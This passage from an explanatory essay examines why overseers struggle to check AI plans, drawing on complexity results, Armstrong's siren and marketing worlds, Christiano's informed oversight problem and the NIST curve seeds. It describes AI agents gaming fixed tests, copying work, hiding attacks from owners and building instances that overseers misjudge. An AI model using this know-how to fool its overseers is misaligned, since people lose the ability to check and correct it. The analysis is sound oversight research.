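Stenseke concludes from many results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. As part of his case, he extends the salad-bar argument to actions. Even with an oracle for how good any outcome would be, an agent that can combine $n$ actions may need about $2^n$ queries, or a number that grows like $n!$ if the order of actions matters. Four actions allow 15 combinations, or 64 when order counts. Real agents have no such oracle and must predict outcomes themselves. Exact probabilistic prediction is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, and planning without a time limit in a world the agent can only partly observe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case.

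Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "perfect" and "impossible" mean. Most of the results are about how long a computation takes, and they assume that P ≠ NP. A machine with enough time would still reach the right answer, so only the undecidable problems rule out a perfect machine altogether. The results also describe worst cases, so a machine could still be right in every case it actually meets. Stenseke himself notes that intractability matters little when the inputs are sure to stay small.

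The choice of moral theory also matters. Stenseke considers the objection that people only have to do what is permissible, not what is best. He replies that one would then have to justify how far from the best an act may fall. This reply is fair if "permissible" means nearly optimal, but it does not apply to the deontological principle in the table, which involves no optimum and which a machine can apply perfectly in polynomial time. A machine can also follow the do-no-harm principle perfectly by doing nothing, because the empty plan always satisfies it.

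That last machine is useless, but it shows that producing a permissible plan can be much easier than judging an arbitrary one. A planner can stick to plans that are easy to check, while an overseer has to judge whatever plan someone else submits. A narrower claim than Stenseke's does hold, and it is the one that matters for oversight: if P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure gives the correct verdict on every plan under any of the five harder principles.

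*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) argues from Turing's halting problem that machines that infer moral principles from the bottom up cannot reproduce human moral reasoning. But Turing's theorem would separate people from machines only if people could settle cases that no algorithm can, and the simulation argument gives reason to doubt this.

### A trade that no two people can make

Economists have a much less controversial standard for dividing goods. A division is wasteful if another division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, and *Pareto optimal* if no such alternative exists.

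Waste can be hard to see even in a small group. Suppose A, B and C hold one item each. A wants B's item, B wants C's, and C wants A's. Each of them values their own item at 2, the one they want at 3 and the remaining one at 1. If A and B swap, A gains 1 but B loses 1, and the other two possible swaps also help one person and hurt the other. But if A takes B's item, B takes C's and C takes A's, all three gain 1.

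When everyone holds exactly one item, such trades are easy to find. We can draw an arrow from each person to everyone whose item they would rather have. If nobody is indifferent between two items, the division is wasteful exactly when some of the arrows form a closed loop. To look for a loop, we can cross out anyone who has no arrow to a remaining person, and repeat until nothing changes. If nobody is left, there is no loop. Otherwise, each remaining person has an arrow to another remaining person, so following the arrows eventually leads round a loop.

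The order in which people were crossed out is then a short proof that the division is not wasteful, because anyone can quickly check that each person wants only items held by people crossed out earlier.

### Trading bundles

People usually own more than one thing, and this makes the problem much harder. Three people can divide 20 items in $3^{20}$ ways, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that examined a million divisions per second would finish in about an hour, but with 40 items it would need about 385,000 years.

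In 2009, Bart de Keijzer and three colleagues proved that deciding whether a division of goods is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Someone can show that a division is wasteful by presenting another that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off, but unless NP equals coNP, there is in general no short proof that can be checked quickly to show that a division is not wasteful.

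The difficulty arises even with two people. Suppose A owns a painting that is worth £99.50 to A and £100.50 to B. B owns gift vouchers in whole pounds, which both value at face value, and neither has any cash. They can trade without leaving either worse off if and only if some of the vouchers add up to £100. If the vouchers are for £17, £23, £31, £38 and £46, they can make such a trade, because 23 + 31 + 46 = 100. If the £46 voucher were for £47 instead, none of the 31 possible combinations would work. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

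However, the voucher problem is hard only when the numbers have very many digits. For a target of £100, a program can go through the vouchers one at a time and list the totals it can make, which never takes more than a hundred entries. The same method works for three people if their valuations are small whole numbers. With 100 items, each worth at most 10 to anyone, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ divisions. But a program only needs to record the highest total C could have for each pair of totals that A and B might receive, which takes about a million entries. Each additional person multiplies the size of the table, so the method becomes impractical for large groups. Haris Aziz and colleagues later found fast tests for other special cases, such as when each person values every item more than all the items they rank below it combined.

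Some Pareto-optimal divisions have a short witness in the form of a positive weight for each person. If every item belongs to the person for whom weight times value is highest, the division maximizes the weighted sum of everyone's value. Any Pareto improvement would raise that sum, so none exists. Whoever makes a division can guarantee such a witness by choosing the weights first and handing out the items accordingly.

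Weights do not always exist, so an overseer who receives a division without them may be unable to find any. When B holds the £47 voucher, the existing division is Pareto optimal. But leaving the painting with A requires A's weight to be larger than B's, and leaving the vouchers with B requires B's weight to be at least as large as A's. No weights meet both requirements, so an overseer who insisted on weights would wrongly reject this division.

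A division that gives everything to one person can be Pareto optimal, so avoiding waste doesn't guarantee fairness. A common test of fairness is whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle to their own. For three people, this takes six comparisons. Deciding whether any division is both envy-free and Pareto optimal is harder than checking a given division for either property. De Keijzer and colleagues proved that this decision problem is complete for a class that contains both NP and coNP. Roughly, one has to find an envy-free division and then show that no other division improves on it.

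### Settling for less

In practice, nobody holds people to such standards. Families divide estates without examining billions of divisions, and officials approve plans without testing every subset of actions. They use approximate standards or judge the procedure instead of the result. This is usually sensible, but both substitutes allow some wasteful divisions and impermissible plans that the original standards would rule out.

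As an approximate standard, an overseer could approve a division if no two people would both gain from a swap, which is quick to check. The division between A, B and C passes this test, even though a three-way trade would make each of them 50% better off. Checking trades among up to ten people would not solve the problem, because eleven people can form the same kind of ring, each wanting only the next person's item.

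Plans have the same weakness. Testing a 300-action plan by skipping one action at a time takes 300 simulations, and skipping every pair takes another 44,850. A plan that opens three river valves, each enough to contaminate the water on its own, passes both tests. The extra valve might be there by accident, but a planner who knew how the overseer tested plans could add it on purpose.

Another option is to accept anything within, say, 5% of the best possible result. For some problems even this is NP-hard, as the next section explains. It also makes sense only for standards that come in degrees, such as the value of a division, so it doesn't work for the do-no-harm principle, which a plan either satisfies or violates.

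Procedural standards avoid the search, but they can allow a wasteful result. Suppose two people take turns choosing from four items, and A goes first. A values the items at 5, 4, 3 and 2, and B values them at 10, 3, 2 and 1. Each always picks the best item left, so A gets the first and third items, for a total of 8, and B gets the second and fourth, for a total of 4. Many people would call this procedure fair, and anyone with a record of the turns can confirm that both sides followed it. The result is still wasteful, because both would be better off if A gave B the first item in return for both of B's. A would then have 9 and B would have 10.

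Moral rules can save effort in a similar way. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated agents that repeatedly faced ten situations, with random values for the consequences of each action. One agent tried every action and then searched through the results each time. Another also tried every action but stored the best one for each situation as a rule, and it reached the same results with a twentieth of the computation. A third took the first action with an acceptable result, which was also much faster than a full search but often led to a worse outcome. Stenseke warns that people who rely on quick rules are optimistic about the rules they have, since further thought might have revealed something better. The stored rules worked so well in the simulation because the agent had already tried every action and the same ten situations recurred.

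## Choosing a future by how good it looks

An overseer could judge plans by where they lead instead of applying rules to them. An AI system would describe complete possible futures, each with steps that would bring it about, and people would pick the future they liked best. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this would be very dangerous if the AI searched through enough futures.

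### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong imagines an AI that wants to do harm but cannot lie. It must describe each future accurately and give steps that really would lead there, so it can only choose which futures to present. Armstrong expects it to design a *siren world*, a future that inspectors find irresistible but that contains terrible suffering where they will not look. Inspectors might find such a world strange at first, then feel they were learning from it what goodness is, and find a new reassurance for every doubt. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so there is plenty of room to hide things.

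The argument holds even without the AI, because a siren world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it. An unlimited search for the future that inspectors rate highest would still find it.

The search can also go wrong without any hidden suffering. Armstrong calls a future a *marketing world* if it ranks at the top because everything in it serves to impress the inspectors. People there might announce their happiness all day in case someone was watching, rather than getting on with their lives as people in a good future mostly would. He compares two superintelligent AIs, one looking after happy, independent people and the other controlling human-like puppets. If both know how an observer will rate them, the one with the puppets can score higher because it can make them do whatever raises the score. Extra stages of inspection make fakes rarer, but a large enough search will still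 find some that pass every stage.

### How many futures to examine

Suppose people draw futures at random, inspect them all and choose the one they rate highest. They will choose a deceptive future if they draw enough futures to include one and rate it above the good ones. In the discussion that followed, Armstrong suggested illustrative figures in which one future in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is deceptive.

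| Futures examined | Chance of finding an acceptable one | Chance of finding a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{98}$ | 1% | 1 in $10^{22}$ |
| $10^{100}$ | 63% | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| $10^{102}$ | almost 100% | 1 in $10^{18}$ |
| $10^{120}$ | almost 100% | 63% |
| $10^{122}$ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

On these figures, the best search examines about $5 \times 10^{101}$ futures and fails less than once in $10^{18}$ attempts. A much larger search almost certainly selects a deceptive future.

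One commenter correctly objected that a smaller search leaves the proportions unchanged, since a randomly drawn future is $10^{20}$ times likelier to be acceptable than deceptive however many are drawn. But people are choosing the top-rated future, so a single deceptive one can outrank $10^{20}$ acceptable ones. Given those proportions, a better procedure is to take the first future that passes inspection and stop, as another commenter proposed and Armstrong accepted. The chance that this future is deceptive is about one in $10^{20}$, roughly a fiftieth of the chance with the best fixed-size search.

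The same objector also asked why a very high score should be a bad sign. The best-looking future is probably not the best one, but that doesn't make it worse than average. If looks and quality were unrelated among the futures that pass a basic standard, choosing the best-looking would on average do neither harm nor good. Armstrong's conclusion therefore also requires that bad futures make up a larger share of the top scorers than of those that merely pass. This is plausible when impressing the inspectors uses up resources that could have made life better, or when whoever writes the proposals designs them to score well. It is false when the score measures exactly what people want. For example, if people want a short tour through Sweden and the score is the tour's length, searching harder can only produce a shorter tour.

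As a remedy, Armstrong suggests considering only the futures that could result from, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions. That gives $2^{25}$ futures, or about 33.6 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world by accident. He also requires that none of the decisions involve switching on an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

The argument depends largely on that proviso. Nobody knows the real frequencies, and if deceptive futures were more common than acceptable ones, a search of any size would be unsafe. Nobody could examine $10^{102}$ futures one by one either, so a practical search needs something that proposes promising candidates. The number of candidates is then a poor guide to the risk, because an AI that has learned to win approval might propose a deceptive future on its first attempt.

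Using an imperfect test to choose plans can go wrong on a much smaller scale. Suppose the waterworks engineer tests every proposed set of rules on the same million valve settings. A planner generates many sets of rules, discards those that fail, and submits the cheapest of the rest. Protection costs money, so the submitted plan is likely to lack it at settings the engineer never tests, even though nobody intended harm.

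The engineer can remove this bias by choosing the test settings at random after the plan arrives. If a fraction $f$ of the settings is dangerous, $m$ random tests miss all of them with probability $(1-f)^m$. A million tests will almost certainly catch a fault that affects one setting in 10,000, but will almost certainly miss a fault that affects only one of the $2^{300}$ settings.

### The unique games conjecture

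Taking the first acceptable future means giving up on the best one, and people might want to know how much they would lose. *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, raised the worry that even getting close to the best could be infeasible. FAI stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably serves human values. The post relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

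The conjecture concerns networks of points joined by links. Each point needs a colour, and each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. Suppose points A and B must match, C must match A, and C must have the colour after B's in the cycle red, green, blue. If A is red, then B is red, so C has to be both red and green. The other two colours for A fail in the same way, so the best colouring satisfies two of the three rules.

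Checking whether a colouring can satisfy *all* the rules is easy, even in a large network. The colour of one point forces the colours of the points linked to it, so one can try each colour for a single point and follow the links. This method fails if a few rules have to be broken, because nobody knows in advance which ones to ignore, and one wrong colour makes the colours that follow from it wrong too.

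The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* gives a concrete version of the conjecture. In this version, the conjecture is that for some number of colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. The number of colours must be at least 100, because a random colouring with $k$ colours satisfies a fraction $1/k$ of the rules on average. The full conjecture is that the same holds with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ in place of 99% and 1%, for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

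These networks matter because if they are hard to approximate, so are many other problems. One is Max-Cut, which a manager would face when assigning workers to two shifts to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A procedure from 1994 always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best assignment would. Johan Håstad later showed that guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard, so no efficient procedure can guarantee a result within 5% of the best unless P = NP. The unique games conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better than 87.8% is NP-hard. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if the conjecture is true, a single general method, semidefinite programming, gives the best guarantee any efficient procedure can offer for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

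The difficulty affects checking solutions as well as finding them because, as with the Swedish tour, measuring one solution does not show how much better another could be. A hard network can be placed beside a small separate one that has 1% of all the rules and is easy to colour perfectly. Colouring the small network correctly and the hard one carelessly satisfies at least 1% of the rules, while the most that any colouring could satisfy is either just under 2% or about 99%. An efficient procedure that could always determine whether a colouring achieves at least half of what is possible would distinguish these cases and so show that P = NP.

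### From conjecture to theorem

When the LessWrong post appeared, one reply said that nobody had good reason to believe the conjecture, which was fair at the time. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that some computer scientists had expected a refutation. Opinion shifted when Khot, Dor Minzer and others proved a version in which the easier networks allow half the rules to be satisfied instead of nearly all. Boaz Barak of Harvard, previously a prominent doubter, called the proof very strong evidence that the conjecture was true.

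An OpenAI model has since proved the full conjecture, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that the proof had a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper unreadable without AI help. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, classes the proof's central construction as new. The certificate is a witness in the sense used here, and it lets people rely on the theorem before anyone can explain why it is true.

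According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), rumours of the AI proof reached Minzer in September and set off a race to publish. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) proved a related conjecture of Khot's by their own methods in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*. It follows that even if a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ, finding such a colouring with any fixed larger number of colours is NP-hard. The approximation results now depend only on P ≠ NP, and no longer on the unique games conjecture.

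### From coloured networks to human values

The post argues that because matter and energy are limited, even a very powerful AI cannot satisfy every human value and must satisfy as many as it can. It describes this task as "essentially isomorphic" to the colouring problem, and probably worse, because human values are numerous, ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. The post acknowledges that some cases are easy and that people can still judge an AI by rules of thumb, but argues that these rules probably would not be good enough.

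Several replies pointed out that the post gives no reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. This is a serious gap. Translating human values into rules on a network would show only that satisfying them is no harder than colouring networks. Showing that it is at least as hard requires the opposite translation, from every network into a situation in which people have matching values. This is possible for narrow models. If a manager cares only about separating quarrelling workers, and any pair may quarrel, the manager's problem is exactly Max-Cut. But nobody has shown that human values as a whole allow such a translation.

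Another reply was that a hard class of problems can include easy cases. One commenter compared the post to a common misuse of Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. It is still easy to write one program that provably halts, and operating systems meet complicated sets of requirements. The post's author answered that it is easier to tell whether an operating system is fast than whether a universe is just. That may be so, but the difficulty there is with the criterion, and the unique games conjecture has no bearing on it. The reply is right that easy cases can exist, but it leaves open whether the particular future someone proposes is one of them.

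This kind of inference has had a small test. A commenter who leaned towards thinking the conjecture was false argued that, if it were true, people should doubt that AI could keep improving itself, because better chips and memory management involve NP-hard problems. An AI later proved the conjecture. Worst-case hardness did not prevent AI systems from becoming good enough to do that, though self-improvement may still have limits.

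Real problems also tend to have structure that a procedure can exploit. One commenter argued that physical influences are local, so networks that describe real situations should have few links per point and often be drawable without crossings. Another replied that chip designers still face hard problems of this local kind. The type of structure matters a great deal. Max-Cut can be solved exactly and efficiently on networks that can be drawn without crossings. Limiting the number of links per point helps less, since *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) derives a hardness result for networks with this limit from unique games. The structure of real problems is therefore a reason for hope, but someone still has to find it and show that it helps.

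### Who chooses the instance

An overseer judges human values together with a plan, and the AI chooses the plan. The best argument for expecting actual cases to differ from worst cases is that nobody chose human values to be hard to satisfy, which is convincing about the values but doesn't cover the plan. An AI that searches for approval may settle on plans that the overseer misjudges, as the planner did with the engineer's fixed tests. This can happen without the AI detecting that the instance is hard, as long as it has learned that the overseer approves this kind of plan.

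An AI could also make hard instances on purpose, by writing questions about the secret prime factors of a large number as logical formulas. Since unique games are NP-hard, the AI could efficiently translate each formula into a network. It would know from the factors whether a colouring can satisfy 99% of the network's rules or at most 1%, and anyone who could always tell could factor the number. The networks would probably be far too large to use in practice, so the argument is only about what is possible in principle. It also assumes that such numbers are typically hard to factor.

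Another reply to the post suggested that complexity might be good news, because if human desires are too hard to compute, a hostile AI will also have trouble manipulating people. But the two tasks are not equally hard, since serving people well means getting most of what they care about right, while manipulating an inspector may require exploiting only one weakness.

The advantage an AI could gain from a hard network is also limited. It could tell the overseer that no plan satisfies more than 1% of people's demands when a plan satisfying 99% exists, and the overseer might have no feasible way to find out. But if each demand is easy to check on its own, the AI could not pass off a plan that satisfies 1% as one that satisfies 99%, because the overseer could count the satisfied demands. Siren worlds are dangerous because some demands, such as the absence of hidden suffering, are hard to check.

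## Work whose origin decides its worth

A smarter inspector might recognize a siren world, but intelligence alone does not solve what Paul Christiano in 2016 called the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer who is smarter than an AI agent can still misjudge its work, because the agent may have noticed something while producing it that the overseer did not.

Christiano gives the example of an agent rewarded for each painting according to how good an overseer thinks it is. The overseer wants original paintings, but the agent could copy the composition of an obscure picture from its training. Even an overseer who knows far more about art than the agent may not know that picture. To judge the painting properly, the overseer has to know what the agent drew on, which examining the painting more closely will not reveal.

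### Why copying pays

In *Informed oversight* (2016), LessWrong contributor jessicat states the problem more generally. An overseer B has a utility function U, where $U(y)$ measures how good an output $y$ really is. An agent A produces $y$ and receives the reward $B(y)$, B's estimate of $U(y)$. Since A works for the reward, it will do what B wants only if it can't find outputs that B overrates. B can still make mistakes, as long as A can't predict their direction. Making B more intelligent than A does not guarantee this, because A needs to know only one relevant fact that B doesn't.

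Suppose A and B can both ask an oracle whether a painting looks good, and one attempt in a million does. A then needs about a million attempts to produce a good original, while B needs only one query to confirm that it looks good. But A could instead slightly alter one of a billion pictures that people already admire, which takes one attempt. The copy is worthless by the standard of U, but the oracle gives the same answer, so B gives the same reward. To catch the copy, B would have to compare it with a billion pictures and allow for every alteration A might have made. Even if B works a thousand times faster than A, cheating takes far less time than either producing a good original or detecting a copy.

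The agent can learn to copy without any wish to deceive. Training strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded, and here copying gets the same reward as painting an original, for a millionth of the effort.

### Proof of worth and proof of guilt

The maker's extra knowledge does no harm when the maker can share it. In one of jessicat's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits only part of the solution. B wants a part that belongs to some complete solution. A partial grid can obey all the rules and still be impossible to complete. For example, if the top row of a 4-by-4 grid begins 1, 2, 3 and the last column has a 4 at the bottom, no rule is broken, but no number can go in the top right corner.

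The example needs a large grid with many solutions. A newspaper Sudoku has only one, so B could solve it and compare the solution with A's fragment. Anyone can fill an empty grid of any size by writing out one row and shifting it, but deciding whether a partly filled grid can be completed is NP-complete. B may therefore be very good at producing solutions and still be unable to tell whether A's fragment belongs to one. This is easy to fix because A already has the complete solution. B can withhold payment until A shows it, and then check every row, column and block.

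Two other examples use a *hash function*, which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length and is designed to be hard to reverse. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. In the first example, $y$ is good if it is the hash of some string that begins with 111. A can make a good $y$ by choosing a string $x$ and hashing 111 followed by $x$. If $x$ has 100 bits, B would have to search about $10^{30}$ possibilities to find it, which would take 40 billion years at a trillion per second. But if A reveals $x$, B can confirm that $y$ is good by computing a single hash.

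The second example reverses the standard, so that $y$ is good if it is *not* the hash of 111 followed by any short string. An honest agent chooses each of the 256 bits of $y$ by tossing a coin. If "short" means at most 100 bits, the chance of producing a forbidden string is less than one in $10^{46}$. A cheating agent picks a short $x$ and submits the hash of 111 followed by $x$. The two strings look alike to B. Revealing $x$ would prove the cheating agent's guilt, but the honest agent has no way to prove its innocence. Even a record of every coin toss would not help, because a cheating agent could copy out $y$ and call it a list of coin tosses.

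A reader of the Arbital copy of *Informed oversight* pointed out this difference between the examples. With the Sudoku and the first hash, the agent can justify its answer, and B can easily give it a reason to do so. With the second hash, a short proof can show only that an answer is bad. The same is true of jessicat's example of cat pictures that may contain hidden messages. A secret key would reveal a message, but nothing comparable shows that a picture has none. B has to give all the pictures the same score, so it either rewards agents that cheat or fails to reward honest ones.

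Wasteful divisions of goods have a similar asymmetry, but in that case there may be nobody who knows whether a better division exists. Here the proof of guilt exists, and the only party who has it would lose by revealing it. The reader on Arbital therefore thought the useful question was how to draw out the arguments against a proposal.

In the second hash example, B can avoid the problem by helping to make the string. A hands over a string, and B tosses a coin for each bit and flips the bit if the coin lands heads. The result is random whatever A did, so B knows without inspecting it that it is almost certainly good. Jessicat mentions provable randomness as an attempted solution but doubts that it extends much beyond this example. The method can't be used to make a cat picture or a set of valve rules, because tossing coins doesn't produce either.

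### Reading the agent's computation

B could also watch A at work. If A consults a store of pictures while painting, B can check which ones it looked at. But if A is a trained neural network, it may have absorbed features of a picture into its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and B would then have no record of A looking anything up. Christiano wrote that overseers would need new techniques for this case, and that delegation might have some inherent limits. Jessicat objects that B would have to understand how A's mind is built, and that a remedy that assumed less would be better.

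Some commenters on Christiano's work discussed a further problem. An overseer who could read an agent's every thought might find no plan to fool the overseer, because the agent may be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. It thinks that way because training tried many variations and kept those that scored well. The search for the flaw took place during training, and the finished agent contains only its result.

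In reply, one commenter proposed keeping the agent's history as well. Developers would save copies throughout training, find the last acceptable one and retrain from there. With a thousand copies, they could inspect the middle one first and halve the range each time, so ten inspections would be enough. This works only if an agent that has gone wrong stays wrong, and each inspection requires a way to recognise a bad agent, which the commenter called a very open question.

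### Paying for explanations

If B cannot read A's thoughts, B could train A to report them. This is straightforward for the Sudoku, since the report can only help A. But a painter who has copied something has an incentive to hide it, because a truthful report lowers the overseer's opinion of the painting. Christiano considered rewarding the explanation separately, so that the total reward is the overseer's approval plus a weight $w$ times how informative the explanation is.

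Whether this works depends on the weight. Suppose the agent's own painting would earn 6 points of approval, and a copied masterpiece would earn 10 if the overseer doesn't know it was copied and 0 if the overseer does. Confessing to the copying gives the overseer 1 unit of information. An honest account of an original painting gives only 0.2, because it reveals little that the overseer didn't already assume.

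| What the agent does | Reward in general | $w = 1$ | $w = 10$ | $w = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paints an original and explains it | $6 + 0.2w$ | 6.2 | 8 | 12 |
| Copies and says nothing | $10$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copies and confesses | $w$ | 1 | 10 | 30 |

On these figures, no weight makes the original painting the agent's best choice. If the weight is small, the agent copies and doesn't disclose it, and if the weight is large, it copies so that it has something to disclose. As the reader on Arbital put it, the agent then chooses an action because it is rich in information.

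With other figures, a suitable weight is easier to find. If the original earned 9 points of approval and its explanation were worth 0.5 units, any weight between 2 and 18 would favour honesty. But the designer would have to know in advance how tempting each kind of cheating is, and one weight would have to suit every task the agent might meet.

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes an overseer that remembers past explanations. It uses them to rate each painting before reading that painting's explanation, and then rewards the explanation only for new information. The first time the agent copies and confesses, it earns 10 points for the painting and the full reward for the confession. If the agent copies the same way again, the overseer recognises the copying and learns nothing new from the confession, so the agent earns nothing and would do better to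 paint an original. Each painting is a separate episode, so the agent has no reason to paint badly now to earn more later.

The scheme tolerates each kind of cheating once, which is acceptable for paintings but not for a plan that could poison a town. Saunders lists other weaknesses. Training becomes harder when each explanation is rewarded only once, and an agent may learn to deceive long before it learns to explain the deception. The scheme also fails if an explanation does not help the overseer recognise the next case. This happens in the second hash example, where a cheat who reveals $x$ exposes only one string. The overseer then fully understands the trick but is no better at spotting it in the other strings.

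### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it did not understand. The agent would then perform no better than its overseer, but developers could strengthen both later.

Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. (Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.) An overseer who rejects such actions gives up their benefits, and so is at a disadvantage to people with less cautious systems. A stronger overseer might eventually understand these actions, but by then a stronger agent would be proposing others that were even harder to understand.

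Wei Dai then asked why the overseer could not approve an action on the grounds that it had visibly worked. Christiano answered with the example of an agent that defends a computer network. The agent receives a reward when its owner sees no sign of an attack, so it may disable whatever would have revealed one. The owner sees good results whether the agent prevents attacks or hides them.

Wei Dai also suggested that the overseer ask, "If I had thought of this myself, would I approve?" Christiano thought this missed a difference, because people who work out a sophisticated plan generally know why it works, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. Wei Dai objected that someone with an unreliable attack detector might try one defence after another and keep the one that happened to fool the detector. The objection is fair, and the failure it describes is the same as choosing the cheapest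 valve rules that pass a fixed set of tests.

The harm from rejecting a plan depends on the alternative. A waterworks can usually continue under its old rules, so its engineer can reject a new plan that nobody understands. A hospital with a dying patient may not have that option. Refusal also helps only when the overseer notices a gap in their understanding. The copied painting and the cat picture don't puzzle anyone, and Christiano warned that an apparently mundane gap could be enough to hide an attack.

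### The seeds of the American curves

Cryptographers had a real problem of this kind for about 25 years. Many secure internet connections rely on *elliptic curves*, which are sets of solutions to equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$, calculated with remainders on division by a large prime. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of curves in a standard for digital signatures. The curves in question each came with a *seed*, a 160-bit string whose hash determined the number $b$. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation.

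The hash was meant to stop anyone from choosing $b$ directly. Anybody could hash the seed and confirm that the curve followed from it. But if the NSA had known of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until the hash produced a weak curve. Trying many seeds was not suspicious in itself, because most seeds give unusable curves and even an honest maker has to try hundreds. A seed chosen for a weakness would look just as random as any other. Although a method of breaking the curve would have proved guilt, years without one were only weak evidence that the seed had been chosen honestly.

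Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had also standardised, was a precedent for suspicion. It used two published points on a curve. Whoever created the points could have known a secret number linking them, and Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that anyone with this number could predict the generator's future output. The points look the same whether or not someone knows the number. In 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. One of the unauthorised changes, to a constant for this generator, let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic.

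The best available account of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who died in 2023. He recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had lost the exact words and later guesses did not match. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for the original words. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he said he did not share the suspicions, because anyone who discovered a weakness in the curves could exploit it, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG gave an advantage only to the holder of its secret. But he wanted to clear up doubts that were harming an otherwise good system.

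In October 2026 an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the answer in less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an employee asked it how the seeds had come about and gave it no hints. The model set aside the joke and guessed that a 1990s programmer would have used an ordinary random number generator. It wrote a program to compare 34 combinations of generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. The chance of this happening by accident was one in 5,810, and the pattern suggested a generator in the standard C libraries. For the other seeds, the model used lattice reduction, a mathematical technique, to reconstruct the generator's internal state from the few bits that survived. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value.

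The starting values were times on a computer's clock, all between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes confirming the result by writing his own version of the procedure.

### What the timestamps settled

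A starting time and a position in the run are a short witness for where a seed came from, and anyone with the program can check them in minutes. The chance that an unrelated seed would have such a witness is less than one in $10^{36}$. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so ten thousand candidates for each second make about 630 billion strings, out of $2^{160}$ possible seeds.

The witness limits how much choice the NSA had, but it does not prove that the curves are strong. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a hypothetical attack in which the agency used 70 bits of freedom, or about $10^{21}$ possible seeds, to find a curve in a small class of weak ones. Valsorda calculates that if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom. That is about a billion possible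 seeds, too few for that attack.

A billion tries would still be enough to find a weak curve if more than about one curve in a billion were weak. The evidence against so large a class of weak curves is older and doesn't depend on provenance. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that researchers outside the NSA would very probably have discovered such a class by then. Provenance rules out a deliberate choice from a small class, and decades of failed attacks make a large one implausible. Most specialists had already trusted the curves because of those failed attacks.

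The joke might have been weaker evidence than the clock. Five words taken from a vocabulary of 2,000 can make about $3 \times 10^{16}$ sequences, even without varying the punctuation. Few of them would pass for a joke, but a determined forger would still have had many more phrases to choose from than seconds. Valsorda had warned in 2023 that recovering the phrase would not be a complete guarantee.

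Some of the history is still missing. Valsorda lists 21 seeds that the generator produces and that pass the known tests, but only 10 of them appeared in the standards, and P-256 came from the second valid seed in its run. He suggests that a bug may have rejected good candidates, but no explanation he tried fits well. He allows for 16 candidates to cover this gap generously. Infobae reports that the Anthropic team also could not explain the seed of a lesser-used curve called B-163, or the choice of *base points* (the published starting points for calculations) on four of the curves. Knowing where the curves came from also doesn't protect against faulty software that uses them, or against quantum computers that may one day break them all.

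The suspicion did harm even though the curves were probably sound all along. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubts weaken trust in the internet's infrastructure. The NSA could have avoided them in 1997 by publishing one line of code and the times at which it ran. Those facts could be recovered later only because the programmer happened to use a weak generator that can be run backwards. Using a strong generator would have been just as honest but would have left nothing to find, so a missing history is not evidence of guilt.

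A record made at the time is therefore worth asking for, but its value depends on how it can be checked. The seed program has to reproduce the published seeds exactly, and it has few settings to adjust. A painter's diary can't be checked this way, and someone who copied a picture can also invent a diary. An overseer who wants to use provenance as evidence should fix the procedure before the work begins and either allow few choices within it or make some of those choices personally, as B did with the coin.

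## Predicted scenes that look right for the wrong reason

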